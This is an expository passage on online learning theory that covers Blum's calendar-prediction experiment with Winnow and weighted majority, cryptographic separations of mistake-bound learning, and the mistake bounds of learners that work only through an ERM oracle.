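*Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms* (Blum, 1997) tested both methods on a task close to helping a person with unstated preferences. An existing program, Calendar Apprentice, suggested the location, length, start time and day of each new meeting, and the user could accept or change the suggestion. Blum replayed the records of two users in chronological order, with 1,685 meetings from two years of the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's calendar and 554 from a second user's.

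Calendar Apprentice was the baseline. Every night it built a decision tree (a branching series of questions) from the latest 180 meetings, turned the tree into rules and added them to its collection. Blum compared it with two kinds of vote:

- In weighted majority, each expert looked at two features, such as the type of event and the attendees' positions. It found the last five meetings with the same values and predicted their most common outcome. An expert's weight halved when it was wrong.
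- In a variant of Winnow, each "specialist" covered one pair of values, such as a meeting with graduate students, and abstained from all other cases. Its weight halved when it was wrong, and grew by half when it was right but the overall vote was wrong.

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions when all the methods used the same features.

| Prediction | User 1: Calendar Apprentice | User 1: weighted majority | User 1: Winnow | User 2: Calendar Apprentice | User 2: weighted majority | User 2: Winnow |
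|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 64 | 70 | 75 | 33 | 67 | 71 |
| Length | 63 | 64 | 71 | 69 | 69 | 73 |
| Start time | 34 | 39 | 51 | 32 | 52 | 58 |
| Day | 50 | 56 | 57 | 37 | 43 | 47 |
| Average | 53 | 57 | 63 | 43 | 58 | 62 |

Winnow had the advantage of learning after every meeting, while Calendar Apprentice learned only overnight. When Blum restricted Winnow to overnight updates, its averages fell to 59% and 56%, still above the baseline. Fixing every weight at 1 also lowered the averages, to 52% and 56%, and combining fixed weights with overnight updates lowered them to 44% and 32%.

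Irrelevant features did little harm, as the theory suggests. Blum increased the number of features from between 11 and 16, depending on the task, to 34, and Winnow's averages rose slightly, to 65% and 63%. By the end of the first user's records, Winnow had 59,731 specialists, but only 561 of them voted on any one meeting. It processed all 1,685 meetings in about 90 seconds on a workstation of the time.

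Winnow also did well when it could skip a prediction if the vote was close. When it predicted the length of only half of the first user's meetings, it was right 86% of the time, compared with about 70% for Calendar Apprentice.

Blum proved a mistake bound for this variant, assuming there is a set of rules that are never wrong and that at least one of them applies to each meeting. With 561 specialists voting, the bound allows about 37 mistakes for each rule in the set. Real calendars did not fit this assumption, partly because habits changed between semesters. Winnow predicted the locations of the first user's meetings with 75% accuracy, but still got about 420 of them wrong.

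The experiment had only two users and a baseline from the early 1990s, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It showed that methods designed for worst-case guarantees could also learn a real person's habits quickly and with little computation.

### Limits from cryptography

Winnow replaces an enormous vote with a short calculation, but this can't be possible for every class if *one-way functions* exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. In *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain*, Blum (1994) used them to build a class that an efficient learner can learn from random examples but not with a reasonable mistake bound. (Here "efficient" and "reasonable" mean that computing time and mistakes grow only polynomially with the length of a case.)

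The class relies on a very long sequence of strings, each labelled "yes" or "no". Given one string in the sequence, a learner can quickly compute any later string and its label, however far ahead. Computing the label of an earlier string would require breaking the one-way function.

An adversary therefore presents the sequence backwards. Each new string comes before all those the learner has seen, so an efficient learner can do no better than guess its label and is wrong about half the time. With random examples, the learner only needs the earliest string it has seen, from which it can compute the label of any later string in the sequence. After 99 examples, about 99% of new strings can be expected to come later than that one.

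For cases of 10,000 bits, Blum's class has 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, one for each secret key that can generate a sequence. Halving would make at most 100 mistakes, but it would have to poll about 10³⁰ candidates. Letting the learner query the labels of strings it chooses doesn't help, because it can't construct a valid earlier string to query.

Blum called the class "very non-natural". At the time, every natural class that researchers could learn efficiently from random examples also had an efficient learner with a mistake bound, although some of these were harder to find. The result rules out a general method for making halving efficient, but it doesn't show that people's goals form a hard class.

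Two later results also rely on cryptographic assumptions. *Computational sample complexity and attribute-efficient learning* constructs a class of decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules. A learner for this class can run in polynomial time or learn from few examples despite many irrelevant features, but it can't do both. Winnow does both for "or" rules. *Samplability makes learning easier* shows that, under a further unproven conjecture, limiting the adversary's computing power can greatly help an efficient learner on some classes.

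### Asking for one candidate at a time

Finding one candidate that fits the record can be much easier than polling them all. For example, if any number of words could be relevant, the words not yet crossed out always form a candidate that fits. *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (2023) therefore studies a learner that can access its class only through an *oracle*, a subroutine that returns a candidate with the fewest errors on a given record. In a realizable problem, this learner still has a finite mistake bound.

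Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2023), in *Simple online learning with consistent oracle*, gave a simpler method with an explicit bound. For a class of Littlestone dimension d, it makes at most on the order of 256ᵈ mistakes. Its predictions are majority votes among candidates that the oracle has already returned:

1. The learner follows the newest candidate until it has made 16 mistakes, requesting a new candidate after each one. Each new candidate has to fit all the cases the learner has got wrong so far.
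2. It then takes a majority vote among the 16 new candidates. When the vote is wrong, it keeps eight of the candidates that voted for the wrong answer and discards the other eight.
3. It repeats this to collect 16 groups of eight, then votes among all 128, and so on with larger and larger groups.

The learner keeps candidates that were wrong because they show how complex the class is. All later candidates have to fit the corrected case, so they disagree with the group of eight about it. That case can then be the top of a mistake tree, with the old group on one branch and newer candidates on the other. If the mistakes continued, the learner would eventually have candidates that shatter a tree of depth d + 1, which is impossible in a class of dimension d.

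In the worst case, the number of mistakes must grow exponentially with the class's dimension d. Suppose an adversary contradicts the learner on 2^(d+1) − 1 new cases, and after each one the oracle returns any rule that fits the record. The learner has then seen at most 2^(d+1) − 1 rules, too few to shatter a tree of depth d + 1, so all of them could belong to a class of dimension d. Kozachinskiy and Steifer raised this lower bound to 3ᵈ by choosing the rules more carefully.

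For d = 5, a learner that knows the class and has unlimited computing time makes at most five mistakes. A learner with only the oracle makes at least 243 in the worst case, and the upper bound is on the order of a trillion. The best base for the exponential bound, between 3 and 256, was left open. Kozachinskiy and Steifer suggest that the number of mistakes may be much lower in practice.

The oracle in their model accepts only records of cases that have already occurred. In *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls*, Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025) let the learner submit any record, even an invented one, and make random choices. The learner still makes on the order of 2ᵈ mistakes in the worst case.

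These guarantees are useful for classes that have a low dimension but are hard to search. For a class given as a finite table of answers, for instance, finding a consistent candidate takes polynomial time, but computing the Littlestone dimension takes more than polynomial time under standard assumptions. For the urgent messages, the dimension is at least 50, and 256⁵⁰ is far more than the number of candidates.

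A learner that knows the cases in advance can avoid the exponential work. Attias and colleagues show that it can find every pattern of answers the class allows on those cases, using an oracle that only reports whether some candidate fits a given record. It can then vote among the patterns instead of the candidates. For T cases and VC dimension v, this takes on the order of T^(v+1) requests. With a thousand cases and v = 1, that is about a million requests. But the class of five-word rules has a VC dimension of at least 50, so the same thousand cases could require on the order of 10¹⁵³.

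*The Complexity of Oracle-Efficient Realizable Transductive Learning* (2026) proves that no general method can avoid this growth. Even a randomised learner with a stronger oracle that accepts any positive or negative weight on each case can't match halving's logarithmic bound with a fixed polynomial number of requests.

For particular classes, randomness can still greatly reduce the number of requests. Suppose a person refuses every dish above a certain level of spiciness, and the assistant knows which thousand dishes it will offer (T = 1,000) but not how spicy each one is. Attias and colleagues' randomised learner makes on the order of log T mistakes and, on average, on the order of log T requests, while their deterministic learner needs on the order of T requests. *An Exponential Deterministic--Randomized Gap in ERM-Oracle Complexity for Thresholds* shows that no deterministic learner can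 close this gap.
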